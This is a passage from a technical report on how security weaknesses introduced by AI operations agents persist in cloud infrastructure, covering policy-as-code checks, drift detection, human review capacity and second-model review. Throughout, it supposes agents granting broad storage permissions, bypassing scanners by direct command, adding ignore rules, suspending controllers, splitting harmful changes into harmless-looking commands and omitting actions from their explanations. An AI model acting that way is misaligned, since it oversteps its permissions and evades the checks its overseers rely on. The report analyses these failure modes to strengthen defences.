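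Based on the coverage figures, such checks could raise *c* to about 54% if a company blocked everything KICS finds and the weaknesses in its changes resembled Krieger and colleagues' 79. At 54% instead of the assumed 70%, the company making 200 changes a day would have an average of 55 open weaknesses instead of 36. If half the changes bypassed the scanner because agents made them directly, *c* would fall to 27% and the average would rise to 87. Some weaknesses are far more common than others, so the true figures could be much better or worse.

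Krieger and colleagues recommend running several scanners or adding rules for the company's own systems, which should raise the coverage. Somebody also has to keep the tools up to date. Terrascan, one of the ten they tested, was archived in November 2025 and is no longer actively developed. Neither Krieger and colleagues nor the GitHub Actions study measures how many companies use scanners, or how many let them block a deployment. If a company treats every finding as advice and nobody acts on it, its *c* is close to zero.

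### When a model writes the rules

Writing rules for a company's own systems takes time and skill, so teams may ask a model to write them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this with 372 plain-language statements about who may do what, such as whether nurses may change prescriptions. They asked Claude to translate each one into Rego in a single attempt.

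Claude returned usable code for only 77 of the statements. Open Policy Agent accepted all 77 rules as valid code, but only 74% passed all the researchers' checks, which included a style check and tests with requests the rules should allow and requests they should refuse.

Some of the failures would leave a system open without producing an error. Eight of the 77 statements prohibited something, and Claude failed to write a correct deny rule for five of them. Typically, it set a default of "not allowed" but wrote no rule to refuse the forbidden action. The pipeline in the storage example checks only whether the `deny` set contains a message. If the policy had only a default and no deny rule, the pipeline would find no message and could let the broad grant through.

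Claude also dropped conditions. Five statements limited people to records they owned, and Claude omitted that limit from three of the five corresponding rules. For example, "Patients may view their own records" would become "patients may view records". Nine statements depended on an item's status, such as whether an order was still pending, and Claude left that condition out of four of the rules.

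The researchers then built a system around the same model. It first breaks a statement into parts, such as the person, the action and the condition, and gives the model a list of field names it may use. It sends compiler and style errors back to the model for correction. A separate program looks for phrases like "their own" in the statement and reports an error if the rule has no matching condition. On the 77 statements, the system raised the share passing all checks to 90.9%. It wrote correct deny rules in seven of the eight cases and included every ownership and status condition. Across all 372 statements, the share with a fully correct rule rose from 15.3% to 50.3%.

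The counts of missing deny rules and conditions come from very small groups, and the statements concern access to applications rather than infrastructure. The system also derives its tests from its reading of each statement, so if it misreads one, the rule and the test may contain the same mistake. Still, the results show that compiling is a weak test, since a simple program that looked for "their own" caught errors that the compiler could not.

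A larger study, *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It had models write access rules for applications in 228 public code repositories, 100 of which used Rego. The models worked from the code, comments and documentation without seeing the developers' rules. When a rule was invalid, the system sent the error message back to the model and asked for a repair. After repairs, 99% to 100% of the Rego policies were valid.

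Other models wrote test requests from the same material, along with the decision each request should receive. The Rego policies gave the expected decision for only 76.3% to 80.2% of these requests. Human reviewers accepted 91.5% of a sample of the Rego tests, so some of the tests were wrong. But if that sample is representative, faulty tests could explain less than half of the disagreements. Many decisions were also complicated, with more than a third depending on six or more conditions.

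Developers' own rules can also be faulty. Mostofa and colleagues found that 52.7% of the Rego policies already in the repositories failed Open Policy Agent's validity check. Some of these may still work in their usual setting. One, for example, depended on functions from another tool that the standard check does not recognise. Owners may notice when a policy cannot load, but the fault in the `aws_iam` condition in the Open Policy Agent guide is harder to notice because the condition loads normally and never matches.

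A team can guard against rules of both kinds by testing each one with a change it must reject and another it must accept. HashiCorp publishes a test alongside its rule on automatic deployment. For the storage rule, the team could keep a few plans to test against, including the broad grant, the same grant written as a list, the three-action grant and the correct repair. If a later edit to the rule let one of the bad plans through, the test would fail before the edit took effect.

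Policy-as-code checks offer little protection against an agent that can edit the rules or their exceptions, so a company should keep both where its operations agents cannot change them.

### What a rule cannot know

Rules work best when a setting is wrong for almost every system. A company can require that no storage bucket is public, that every disk is encrypted and that nobody switches off the audit log. A program can check each of these requirements without any information about why someone proposed the change. If a few systems need an exception, such as a bucket that serves images for a public website, the company can list them. Organisation-wide deny rules can enforce some of these requirements even when an agent changes a system directly.

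The storage example is harder because the same statement can be right for one service and excessive for another. A backup program may need to read every folder in a bucket and write to it, while the reporting service needs to read only one folder. Podala Narasimha notes that policy can block arguments known to be harmful but cannot be used to determine whether a permitted action is wise. For example, restarting a program may be allowed but still be the wrong response to a fault in the database it depends on.

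A company can supply some of the missing knowledge by recording what each service is for and which data it uses. A rule can then check each new permission against that record. This works well for stable services, but the record may be out of date during an incident. If the sales team moved its files to a new folder that morning, the rule would block access to the new folder, which the report needs, and still allow access to the old one. The rule could send the change to a person for approval, but that person would need to know that the files had moved.

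## What drift detection can find

Most policy-as-code checks examine a change before it takes effect, and many cover only changes made through configuration files. Drift detection examines the running system afterwards, so it can find a change that an agent made by direct command. In the earlier model, drift detection can reduce *T*, the time a weakness stays open.

### Declared, recorded and running

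In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three descriptions of a cloud system. The *declared configuration* is the set of files that specify what should exist. The *recorded state* is a file in which Terraform lists the resources it manages and the settings it last found on them. The *running configuration* is what actually exists at the cloud provider. No single document contains the running configuration, so a tool has to query the provider about each resource separately, and it can query only resources it already has a record of.

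Suppose the files declare that the bucket `example-company-data` blocks public access, and an agent turns the block off from the command line. In the files and in Terraform's record the block is still on, but in the running system it is off. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan in three steps:

1. It reads the live settings of the resources in its record and updates the record to match, which HashiCorp calls a *refresh*. The record now shows the block as off.
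2. It compares the files with the updated record and finds that they disagree about the block.
3. It proposes the changes that would make the running system match the files. Here, it proposes to turn the block back on.

A drift check is a plan of this kind that nobody has to apply. According to HashiCorp's *Health*, HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, runs such checks periodically and notifies the team of any difference. A team can also request a *refresh-only* plan, which compares the running system with the record and proposes no repair. Applying it only updates the record. A second refresh-only plan would then find nothing new, even though the files still disagree with the running system.

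CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, groups the resources declared in a template into a *stack*. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, CloudFormation works out each expected setting from the template and its parameters, compares it with the live setting and marks the resource as in sync, modified, deleted or not checked.

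Kubernetes tools can also repair the difference. A *controller* is a program that repeatedly moves a system towards a desired state, as a thermostat does (Kubernetes' *Controllers*). Flux and Argo CD are controllers that take the desired state from version-controlled files. In an example from Flux's reference documentation, the controller compares the cluster with the files every ten minutes and corrects any drift. Argo CD synchronises every two to three minutes by default, but a change to the live cluster triggers a correction only if the team has switched on the self-heal option (Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*).

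### The broad grant by each route

Suppose the reporting service's permission policy is defined in Terraform files, and the engineer removed the sales permission by editing those files. The agent sees the failed report and changes the live policy to allow every storage action on every resource. At the next drift check, Terraform flags the statement in the live policy that isn't in the files. The team can learn about the added access even though the nightly report works and the alert has cleared.

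The check would also flag the narrow repair, because the files don't contain that either. According to HashiCorp, drift can be resolved by overwriting the live setting or by updating the files to match it. Overwriting would remove the permission that the nightly report needs, so the report would fail again and restart the agent. Copying the live policy into the files would make the broad grant permanent. The right repair is to declare the narrow permission in the files and apply it, but somebody first has to work out what the service needs.

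Suppose the agent edits the files instead, a colleague approves the change and Terraform applies it. The files, the record and the live policy then all contain the broad statement, so the nightly check finds no drift. If an engineer later narrows the live policy by hand, the check will report the safer policy as drift.

In the earlier model, a company making 200 changes a day lets 1.2 new weaknesses a day into production. If half of them arrive by direct command and drift checks lead to their removal within a day, while the other half arrive through the files and still last 30 days, the average number open falls from 36 to 18.6. Even instant removal of the first half would leave an average of 18 open.

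Drift detection would help most if the engineer had removed the sales permission by hand. The files would still contain it, so an agent that checked for drift before trying a repair would find it missing. Restoring the declared policy would fix the report without granting extra access.

### Settings and times the check misses

A change made by direct command can also escape detection. Terraform refreshes only the resources it manages, according to HashiCorp's *Detecting and managing drift with Terraform*. Suppose the agent leaves the service's existing policy alone and attaches AWS's ready-made *AmazonS3FullAccess* policy to the role. Terraform treats the attachment as a separate resource, and no file declares it, so the check will normally report nothing. Yang and colleagues write that engineers have to look for unmanaged resources by searching audit logs, tickets and the provider's services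 and regions. Some commercial tools scan the whole account instead, which requires constant requests to the provider.

Changes to default protections are easy to miss for a similar reason. AWS says that CloudFormation checks only the settings that a template or its parameters set explicitly. Since new buckets block public access by default, a template may omit that setting. If an agent then turned the block off, the drift check would not report the change. AWS therefore advises customers to declare any setting they want to track, even if they keep its default value.

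A clean result may also cover less than it appears to. CloudFormation does not check which encryption key a resource uses, and a check on a stack leaves out any stacks nested inside it. A stack still gets the status `IN_SYNC` if none of its resources support drift detection.

Teams also deliberately exclude some settings from drift checks. For example, an autoscaler changes how many copies of a program run as demand rises and falls, and a drift check would report every change. With the `ignore_changes` option, Terraform ignores chosen attributes of a resource when it plans updates, or every attribute if the option is set to `all` (HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*). Flux added a similar option for individual fields in August 2026.

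Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) warns that an ignore rule without a target applies to every resource in the group. The controller also keeps manual changes to ignored values. If a company set Flux to ignore the number of copies of every program, an agent could reduce a log collector to zero copies and Flux would not restore it. An agent that can edit the files could also add such a rule, and a reviewer might take it for an attempt to reduce false alarms.

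Periodic checks can also find weaknesses late or miss them. An older version of HashiCorp's *Health* gives an interval of about 24 hours, so a weakness would exist for 12 hours on average before the next check. If an agent made a storage bucket public at 1 p.m. and private again at 3 p.m., a check at midnight would find nothing, though a stranger could have copied the files in between. AWS can run CloudFormation's check when a configuration changes as well as periodically (AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check*), which shortens the delay for the settings it covers.

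An agent's own activity can delay drift checks. HCP Terraform pauses them after a failed run until a run succeeds, and cancels a check in progress when a new run starts. HashiCorp warns that frequent runs may prevent the checks altogether. An agent that keeps retrying a repair through Terraform could trigger both the pause and the cancellations. Each new plan normally reveals drift too, since it starts with a refresh, but an option that speeds up planning skips the refresh.

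### Finding the security change among the rest

When a check does report a dangerous change, the team still has to notice it. Terraform lists differences without ranking their risk, so *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts them into four risk levels. For example, it rates changes to permissions, firewall rules and public access as critical, and changes to descriptive tags as low.

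Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test environment on AWS. Only 8 concerned security, and 34 came from autoscaling. Showing only the two highest levels cut the list to 17 changes and kept 7 of the 8 security changes, which is 87.5%, not the 94% given in the paper. The tool missed a change to the version of the software that runs a function. The test included few security changes and the researcher chose the mix, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work in a real company.

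The severity levels depend on which setting changed, not on its new value. A broad storage grant, a narrow storage grant and an urgent removal of access would all rank as critical because they all change a permission policy. Bhagvanthakur leaves ranking changes by their new values to future work.

Scans initially failed on 80% of the environment's Terraform workspaces because variable files were missing. Finding those files automatically raised the share of successful scans to 85%. A team that counts failed scans as clean would miss any drift in the remaining 15%.

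### When restoration removes a fix

Automatic restoration can cut *T* to minutes without anyone having to read a report. If an agent gives a program extra permissions by editing a role that Flux manages, Flux restores the declared role at its next check. But if the agent creates a new role by direct command, the role stays, because Flux deletes only objects that it applied earlier and that are no longer in the files.

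Restoration can also make a system less secure. Suppose the Terraform files contain the broad storage grant, and an engineer discovers that an intruder is using the reporting service's identity. The engineer narrows the live policy by hand because that is the quickest way to protect the payroll files. If a pipeline then applies the unchanged Terraform files, it restores the broad grant and the intruder regains access. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes the same problem in *It’s Not All Bad! Using Cloud Drift for Teachable Moments*. In its example, somebody had encrypted a database in the cloud but not in the code, so applying the code overwrites the fix.

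In November 2025, AWS introduced *drift-aware change sets*, a partial remedy for CloudFormation (AWS, 2025). An ordinary change set, CloudFormation's preview of a deployment, compares the new template with the previous one. In the example, both templates contain the broad grant, so the preview would show no change to the policy. A drift-aware change set also reads the live policy, so a reviewer can see that the deployment would remove the engineer's fix. If the reviewer approves it anyway, CloudFormation makes the live resource match the template, even where the template has not changed (AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*).

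*Incident Response*, part of the emergency procedures at GitLab, which makes software for developers, tells staff that Flux can undo their fixes. It gives the command to suspend Flux and reminds them to resume it afterwards. If they forget, Flux won't correct later changes to the cluster. An operations agent might run the same command if Flux keeps undoing its repair, so a company should not let its agents suspend Flux without approval.

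Restoration can also cause an outage. Flux's announcement describes a small cluster whose files specified many more copies of a program than the autoscaler's minimum. At every check, Flux raised the number of copies, which forced the cluster to add a machine. The autoscaler then lowered the number, and the machine was no longer needed. The cycle repeated until it became a serious incident. An agent and a controller could similarly keep reversing each other's changes to a permission, with the service failing after each restoration.

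### Repairs that copy the weakness into the files

Updating the files avoids this conflict, but it can write a temporary weakness into the declared configuration. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* starts with a server whose files open port 22, used for remote login, to every internet address. The learner manually replaces that firewall rule with one that opens port 8080, used for a web page, to every address. The drift report shows the identifiers of the old and new firewall groups, but not that the new group opens a port to every address.

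The tutorial then adds the new rule to the files and reattaches the old one, which leaves both ports open on the server. This is reasonable for a short demonstration, and remote login still requires a key. On a production server, the same steps could make an emergency exception permanent, and later drift checks would treat it as correct.

Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system of AI agents that does this updating automatically. They interviewed staff at a major cloud provider, who said that engineers bypass the files to fix incidents quickly, try out performance settings and switch on temporary diagnostics. The engineers may then forget to add the changes to the files.

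NSync starts from the provider's audit log, which records changes made by any tool and so includes resources that Terraform doesn't know about. It discards requests that only read data and combines the rest into a short list of lasting changes. An agent then edits the Terraform files to match, uses a read-only tool to compare the result with the running system, and revises its edits until no differences remain.

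The researchers tested NSync on 372 changes across five public Terraform projects. Most of the changes came from AWS's instructions for common tasks, such as turning on monitoring for a server. The researchers compared NSync with a general-purpose agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted a repair as correct if Terraform would then make no changes beyond adding outside resources to its record.

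| | General-purpose agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 71% | 97% |

These are good results for copying changes, but NSync is designed on the assumption that the team wants to keep every change. The researchers leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. If an operations agent had granted the broad storage permission, a successful run of NSync would write it into the files, and the next drift check would find nothing. The general-purpose agent sometimes failed by proposing to apply the old files and undo the change. That was always an error in this test, but it would be the right response to an unauthorised grant.

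NSync also discards temporary changes, such as the creation of a server that somebody later deleted. This makes sense for updating files, which don't need to include a server that no longer exists. But a security team would want to know if the server had exposed customer data for an hour, so the team should search the full log.

### Comparison with a fixed baseline

A *security baseline* is a fixed list of requirements for a system's settings, such as a ban on public storage buckets. A baseline check tests the running system against that list, regardless of what its configuration files specify. The SHIELDS agents ran this kind of check when they scanned machines against a government standard.

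This difference matters for weaknesses present from the start. A drift check would have found nothing wrong with Mage AI's old default settings, which required no login, because the running system matched the declaration. A baseline that required a login on every public page would have caught the problem.

The next table compares a drift check with a baseline rule that no service may have every storage action on every resource. The three-action grant comes from the previous part and is limited to one bucket.

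| Change | Drift check | Baseline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent puts the broad grant in the live policy | Reports it | Reports it |
| Agent puts the broad grant in the files, and a colleague merges it | Finds nothing | Reports it |
| Agent attaches a ready-made full-access policy to the live role | Usually finds nothing | Reports it, if the rule covers attached policies |
| Agent puts the three-action grant in the live policy | Reports it | Finds nothing |
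| Agent puts the three-action grant in the files, and a colleague merges it | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Engineer narrows a broad grant by hand | Reports it | Finds nothing wrong |

A company therefore benefits from running both checks. The fifth change passes both, so the colleague who approves the merge is the main safeguard against it.

Some products combine the two methods. Palo Alto Networks' *Investigate, prioritize and remediate IaC drift issues* describes alerts for live resources that violate a security policy when their template does not. These alerts would leave out harmless differences, such as the engineer's emergency fix. But they would also miss the merged broad grant, because the template violates the policy too, so the company must also check the template.

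HashiCorp also offers *continuous validation*, which tests conditions that a team has written into its Terraform files. HashiCorp's examples check that a website responds and that a certificate is not due for renewal. A team could add a condition that a storage bucket still blocks public access. But the conditions are in the same files as the configuration, so an agent that can edit those files could weaken both in one change.

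### Agents that check for drift

An agent can investigate drift by querying the system and comparing the results with the declaration, but a tool may return a wrong result without reporting an error. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable at a stored address. If the network has since given that address to another machine, the tool reports success and the agent wrongly concludes that the server is healthy.

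RIVA divides the work between two agents. A verifier chooses a property from the specification and decides whether the system satisfies it. A second agent devises a command to test the property, runs it and adds the result to a shared history. The verifier must wait until the history contains *K* results from different tools before reaching a conclusion. With *K* = 2, for example, the agents might test a server by pinging it and then by sending it a message. The method assumes that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

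The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect faults, locate them and identify their causes. They compared it with a single agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. In some runs, they made either the log-reading tool or the performance-measurement tool return an empty answer. Both systems used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| System | All tools correct | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
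|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, *K* = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, *K* = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, *K* = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, RIVA with *K* = 2 solved 50.0% of tasks when a tool was faulty, compared with 27.3% for the single agent. But the single agent did almost as well with a faulty tool as without one, so RIVA's advantage can't come mainly from recognising bad answers. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's gain when the tools work correctly to dividing the work between two agents. Yet RIVA with *K* = 1 has the same two agents and does no better than the single agent, which suggests that requiring a second test was important.

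RIVA scored higher with faulty tools than with correct ones, so the percentages are probably imprecise. With *K* = 3 it failed every task because the benchmark did not provide three different ways to test the same property, and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. The researchers call the benchmark too restrictive and want one closer to real infrastructure-as-code. The tasks involved diagnosing faults, not comparing files with a running system, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift detection.

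A second test could still be useful for permissions. If the reporting service's live policy appears narrow but the service can open a payroll file, another policy must be granting access. An agent that read only the first policy would miss this.

### How common drift is and how long it lasts

The available figures on how often companies experience drift and how long it lasts come from industry surveys, not independent measurements. Bhagvanthakur cites a 2024 report by Firefly, which sells drift detection, for the claim that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. Firefly's *The State of IaC 2025* (2025) found that less than a third monitor drift continuously, and Firefly's *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (2026) reports more drift incidents and slower repairs.

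The only estimate of duration is vague and comes from an undated survey summary, *As cloud complexity continues to escalate, visibility becomes a top challenge*, which reports that 40% of respondents spend days to weeks repairing drift. Such surveys are unreliable because some respondents, also 40% in this one, cannot detect drift at all and so don't know how much they have. Even the others may know only when they found a change, not when it was made.

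The surveys also don't separate a widened permission from an extra copy of a web server, or an agent's changes from an engineer's. Some other figures don't measure drift. Reach Security (2026) reports that 97% of the organisations it surveyed had a breach or near miss in the past year because of misconfigured security tools, but a tool can be misconfigured without having drifted from a declared setting.

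Researchers could get better figures from the audit logs that NSync reads. They would compare each change in the log with the files in force at the time, then measure how long the two differed and whether the change widened access. If each agent had its own identity, the same logs would show how much of the drift came from agents.

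## What human review of changes can catch

A colleague who reviews a pull request can catch excessive permissions that the automatic checks miss, but has to work out what the change would allow from fairly little information.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer usually starts with the edited lines, the plan that Terraform computed and the author's explanation. Suppose the agent restores the nightly sales report by attaching an existing policy, `data-reader`, to the reporting service's role:

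```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy_attachment" "reporting" {
  role       = "reporting-service"
  policy_arn = "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/data-reader"
}
```

The plan lists one resource to add, with the same role and policy address. The agent correctly explains that the change restores access to the sales files, but the reviewer needs other information to judge the change.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Where to find it |
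|---|---|
| What `data-reader` allows | The policy's text, perhaps in another team's files |
| Whether another rule blocks some of that access | The buckets' own policies and the organisation's deny rules |
| Whether an outsider could reach the service | Firewall and load balancer settings |
| Which files the report needs | The program's code |

A single flaw in the service's code could expose the payroll files if the `data-reader` policy covers every bucket, no other rule protects those files, and the service has a public web page. The same four lines are harmless if the policy covers only the sales folder.

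A careful reviewer with enough time and access can look all this up. But the agent's explanation may not prompt them to, because an agent that never checked what else the policy allows can't mention it. Jha, Triedman and colleagues found that agents also leave out things they have done.

### Whether experts agree on what matters

Reviewers may also disagree about whether a change raises a security question at all. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to score a sample of scenarios from GenIaC-SecBench, partly on whether each posed a meaningful security decision. Their agreement on that criterion was only 0.059, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

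Fleiss' kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

*P* is the share of rating pairs that match, averaged over the scenarios. For example, if two raters answer yes and the third answers no, one of the three pairs matches. *Pₑ* is the share that would match if the raters gave each answer as often as they did overall, but without looking at the scenario. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

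If the practitioners could answer only yes or no, and half of their answers were yes, *Pₑ* would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a kappa of 0.059 would mean that about 53% of pairs matched. If 90% of the answers were yes, *Pₑ* would be 0.82, and the same kappa would mean that about 83% of pairs matched. Practitioners can therefore agree often even when kappa is low, but in both cases one practitioner's answer to a scenario would hardly help to predict another's.

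The three specialists agreed more on whether a scenario was plausible (0.391). The panel was small, and it judged task descriptions, which may be harder to judge than a finished change with its plan. Still, a company that tells its engineers to escalate "anything security-relevant" relies on a judgement that these specialists did not agree on.

### Approving an agent's commands one at a time

Some companies rely on a person to approve each command before an agent runs it. That person sees the commands one at a time, often while waiting for the agent to finish, whereas someone reviewing a pull request sees the complete change and can run tests, ask questions and come back the next day.

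An agent can spread a harmful change over commands that each look harmless. It might attach a broad policy to an unused role, then switch the reporting service to that role. The first command affects no running program, and permissions don't appear in the second.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic presents both figures as signs of approval fatigue.

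A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object to some things, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

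To measure reviewers' attention, Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a production system. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that replaces most prompts. But even if production engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

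Many commands run without a person reviewing them. Coding agents offer settings that range from asking the user to confirm every action to full autonomy, as Ji and colleagues describe. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and that almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some commands.

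### What happens to agents' pull requests

Pull request reviewers have more information, but there is little evidence that they catch the security faults in agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), the largest study of infrastructure changes, collected 349,156 pull requests opened in public GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. It calls an agent *disclosed* if the pull request itself identifies it, and *silent* if only the individual edits show traces of it.

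| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Compared with people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Simple automation programs opened the rest of the proposals. Silent agents have the highest overall merge rate, probably because developers use them more in repositories that merge most proposals. Reviewers may examine disclosed agents' work more strictly, or developers may supervise that work less before submitting it.

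The researchers also had a language model label the pull requests that broadened permissions. After correction for labelling errors, the estimated share was 14.2% for silent agents and 9.8% for people, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. Within the same repository, maintainers merged silent agents' permission-broadening changes about as often as people's. Many of those changes may have been necessary, so this doesn't show that the maintainers were wrong to merge them.

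A pull request closed without merging is also poor evidence that somebody found a fault. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers explicitly rejected only 2.8% of such pull requests from silent agents and 6.4% of those from disclosed agents. Most had no stated reason, and others were closed because a newer version had replaced them.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Of those that had closed, 61.5% merged, compared with 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests in the same repositories. Agents' other pull requests merged more often (77.3%) than their security-related ones, but the difference disappeared among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, which usually closed within minutes whether or not they concerned security. That is worrying if the smallest files have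 the largest security gap, as in Shaw's data.

Half of the changes to configuration or compliance settings closed within about 52 minutes, while the median for new security features was about ten hours. A quick decision may mean that a change was easy to check. The configuration changes also had the longest average time to close, 127 hours, so a few must have stayed open for a very long time.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of what review filters out. They ran the Semgrep scanner on the code before and after each of 675 security-related pull requests by agents, and 104 added at least one finding. Their per-agent results add up to 51 of 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%) with new findings. If reviewers had been filtering out the weaknesses Semgrep detects, the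 share should have been clearly higher among the rejected pull requests.

Some of the findings may have been false alarms that reviewers rightly ignored, and more than a third of all findings concerned inefficient text-matching patterns. The comparison may also miss faults that agents corrected during review. Semgrep mostly flagged application code, so the result may not apply to permissions, although excessive permissions are hardly easier to spot.

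In some cases nobody reviews the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on GitHub were less likely than people's to receive any review, although the gap was narrowing. Agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's in every month of the study.

### How many changes a person can review

The company described earlier makes 20 configuration changes a day. If a careful review takes ten minutes, including looking up other policies, those changes need 200 minutes of review. If each reviewer can spend two hours a day on reviews, two reviewers have 240 minutes between them and can review them all.

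If agents raise the number to 200 changes a day, reviewing them all carefully would take more than 33 hours a day, or 17 reviewers. The original two could spend 72 seconds on each change, or review 24 properly and approve the other 176 without proper review. Longer changes would take even more time to review, and in Barrak and colleagues' data, the median pull request by a silent agent was about four times as long as a person's.

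The tenfold increase is an assumption, and measured increases have so far been smaller. The monthly number of infrastructure pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' data almost tripled in 16 months. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year. Even with this smaller increase, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

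*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. The company got close in ten months. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved without comment. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, which is reassuring about visible faults, but engineers would not reverse a permission change they had not noticed.

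A company could respond by requiring a manager or central board to approve changes. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, studied this kind of approval before agents existed. In the survey behind its *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers at delivering software. *State of DevOps 2019* found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

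This result, often cited against approval boards, has limited bearing on silent degradation. The survey shows a correlation, and a change that quietly widens access would not normally count as failed. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still recommends review by colleagues, supported by automatic tests, but warns against putting every change through the same process. It advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny.

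### Sending people only the risky changes

The main response to the capacity problem follows that advice: people would review only the changes that widen access, reduce logging or cannot be undone, and a program would show them the security effect. For the `data-reader` example, a tool that analyses what policies allow could report that the reporting service would gain access to 40 more buckets, including payroll, so the reviewer would not have to work this out from four lines.

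If 14.2% of the company's 200 daily changes broadened permissions, the rate Barrak and colleagues estimate for silent agents, reviewers would receive about 28 such changes a day, plus any irreversible changes and cuts in logging. Two people can review 24 changes a day, or 48 if the tool halved the time per review.

Reviewers can then catch a risky change only if the sorting sends it to them. In an exploratory exercise, Barrak and colleagues suggest which kinds of change a team might delegate to agents. Their "delegate" group includes modifications and, tentatively, fixes, because fewer than 15% of these carried a risk such as broader permissions. But about 12% of the agents' fixes broadened permissions. The broad storage grant is also a fix, so a company that sorted changes by type could send it straight to production. Sorting changes by what they would allow is safer.

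Even the effect of a change can be hard to recognise. AWS gives the example of a policy that lets users start and stop only machines tagged with their own username. Anyone who edits a machine's tag transfers control of that machine. The policy itself stays the same, and a tool that treats tags as descriptive labels would class the edit as harmless.

A system that sorts code changes by risk can miss harmful ones. Meta's model scores each change for the risk of a harmful outcome, mainly a production incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes pass as lower-risk.

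The next table applies those rates to the company making 200 changes a day, 4 of which weaken security. It assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the weakening changes they examine carefully, that no automatic checks run, and that each weakness stays open for 30 days.

| Arrangement | Changes reviewed a day | Weakening changes stopped a day | Average open weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 reviewers examine everything | 200 | 2.4 | 48 |
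| Two reviewers examine a random selection | 24 | 0.3 | 111 |
| Two reviewers examine the riskiest 10% | 20 | 1.4 | 77 |

Sorting makes the two reviewers about five times as effective as random selection, but it still leaves 1.6 weakening changes a day that no person sees.

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because silent degradation causes no incident for a model like Meta's to learn from. Meta also lets some kinds of automated change skip human review if they have a clean record, which includes causing no incidents for 60 days. A routine that widened permissions every time could keep a clean record. However, Meta also uses a language model to look for security flaws, and a change can't be approved automatically if the model finds one.

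Meta's automatically reviewed changes cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of its other changes. But Meta had already selected those changes as low-risk, so the lower rate doesn't show that the automated system reviews as well as a person would.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends a further stage that checks the sorting decisions. Reviewers could, for instance, examine a random sample of the changes classed as harmless. In the last row of the table, 180 changes a day skip review and 1.6 of them weaken security. Reviewers who sampled five a day would find a weakening change about once every 22 days. This could reveal a fault in the sorting rules over several months, but it would stop very few bad changes. A company should therefore also have a person review any change whose effect the tool cannot determine.

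### Review by a second model

A second model can examine every change without tiring. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to check commands that its simpler rules don't already allow. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the decision. Its default rules require it to block actions that weaken security, such as disabling logging.

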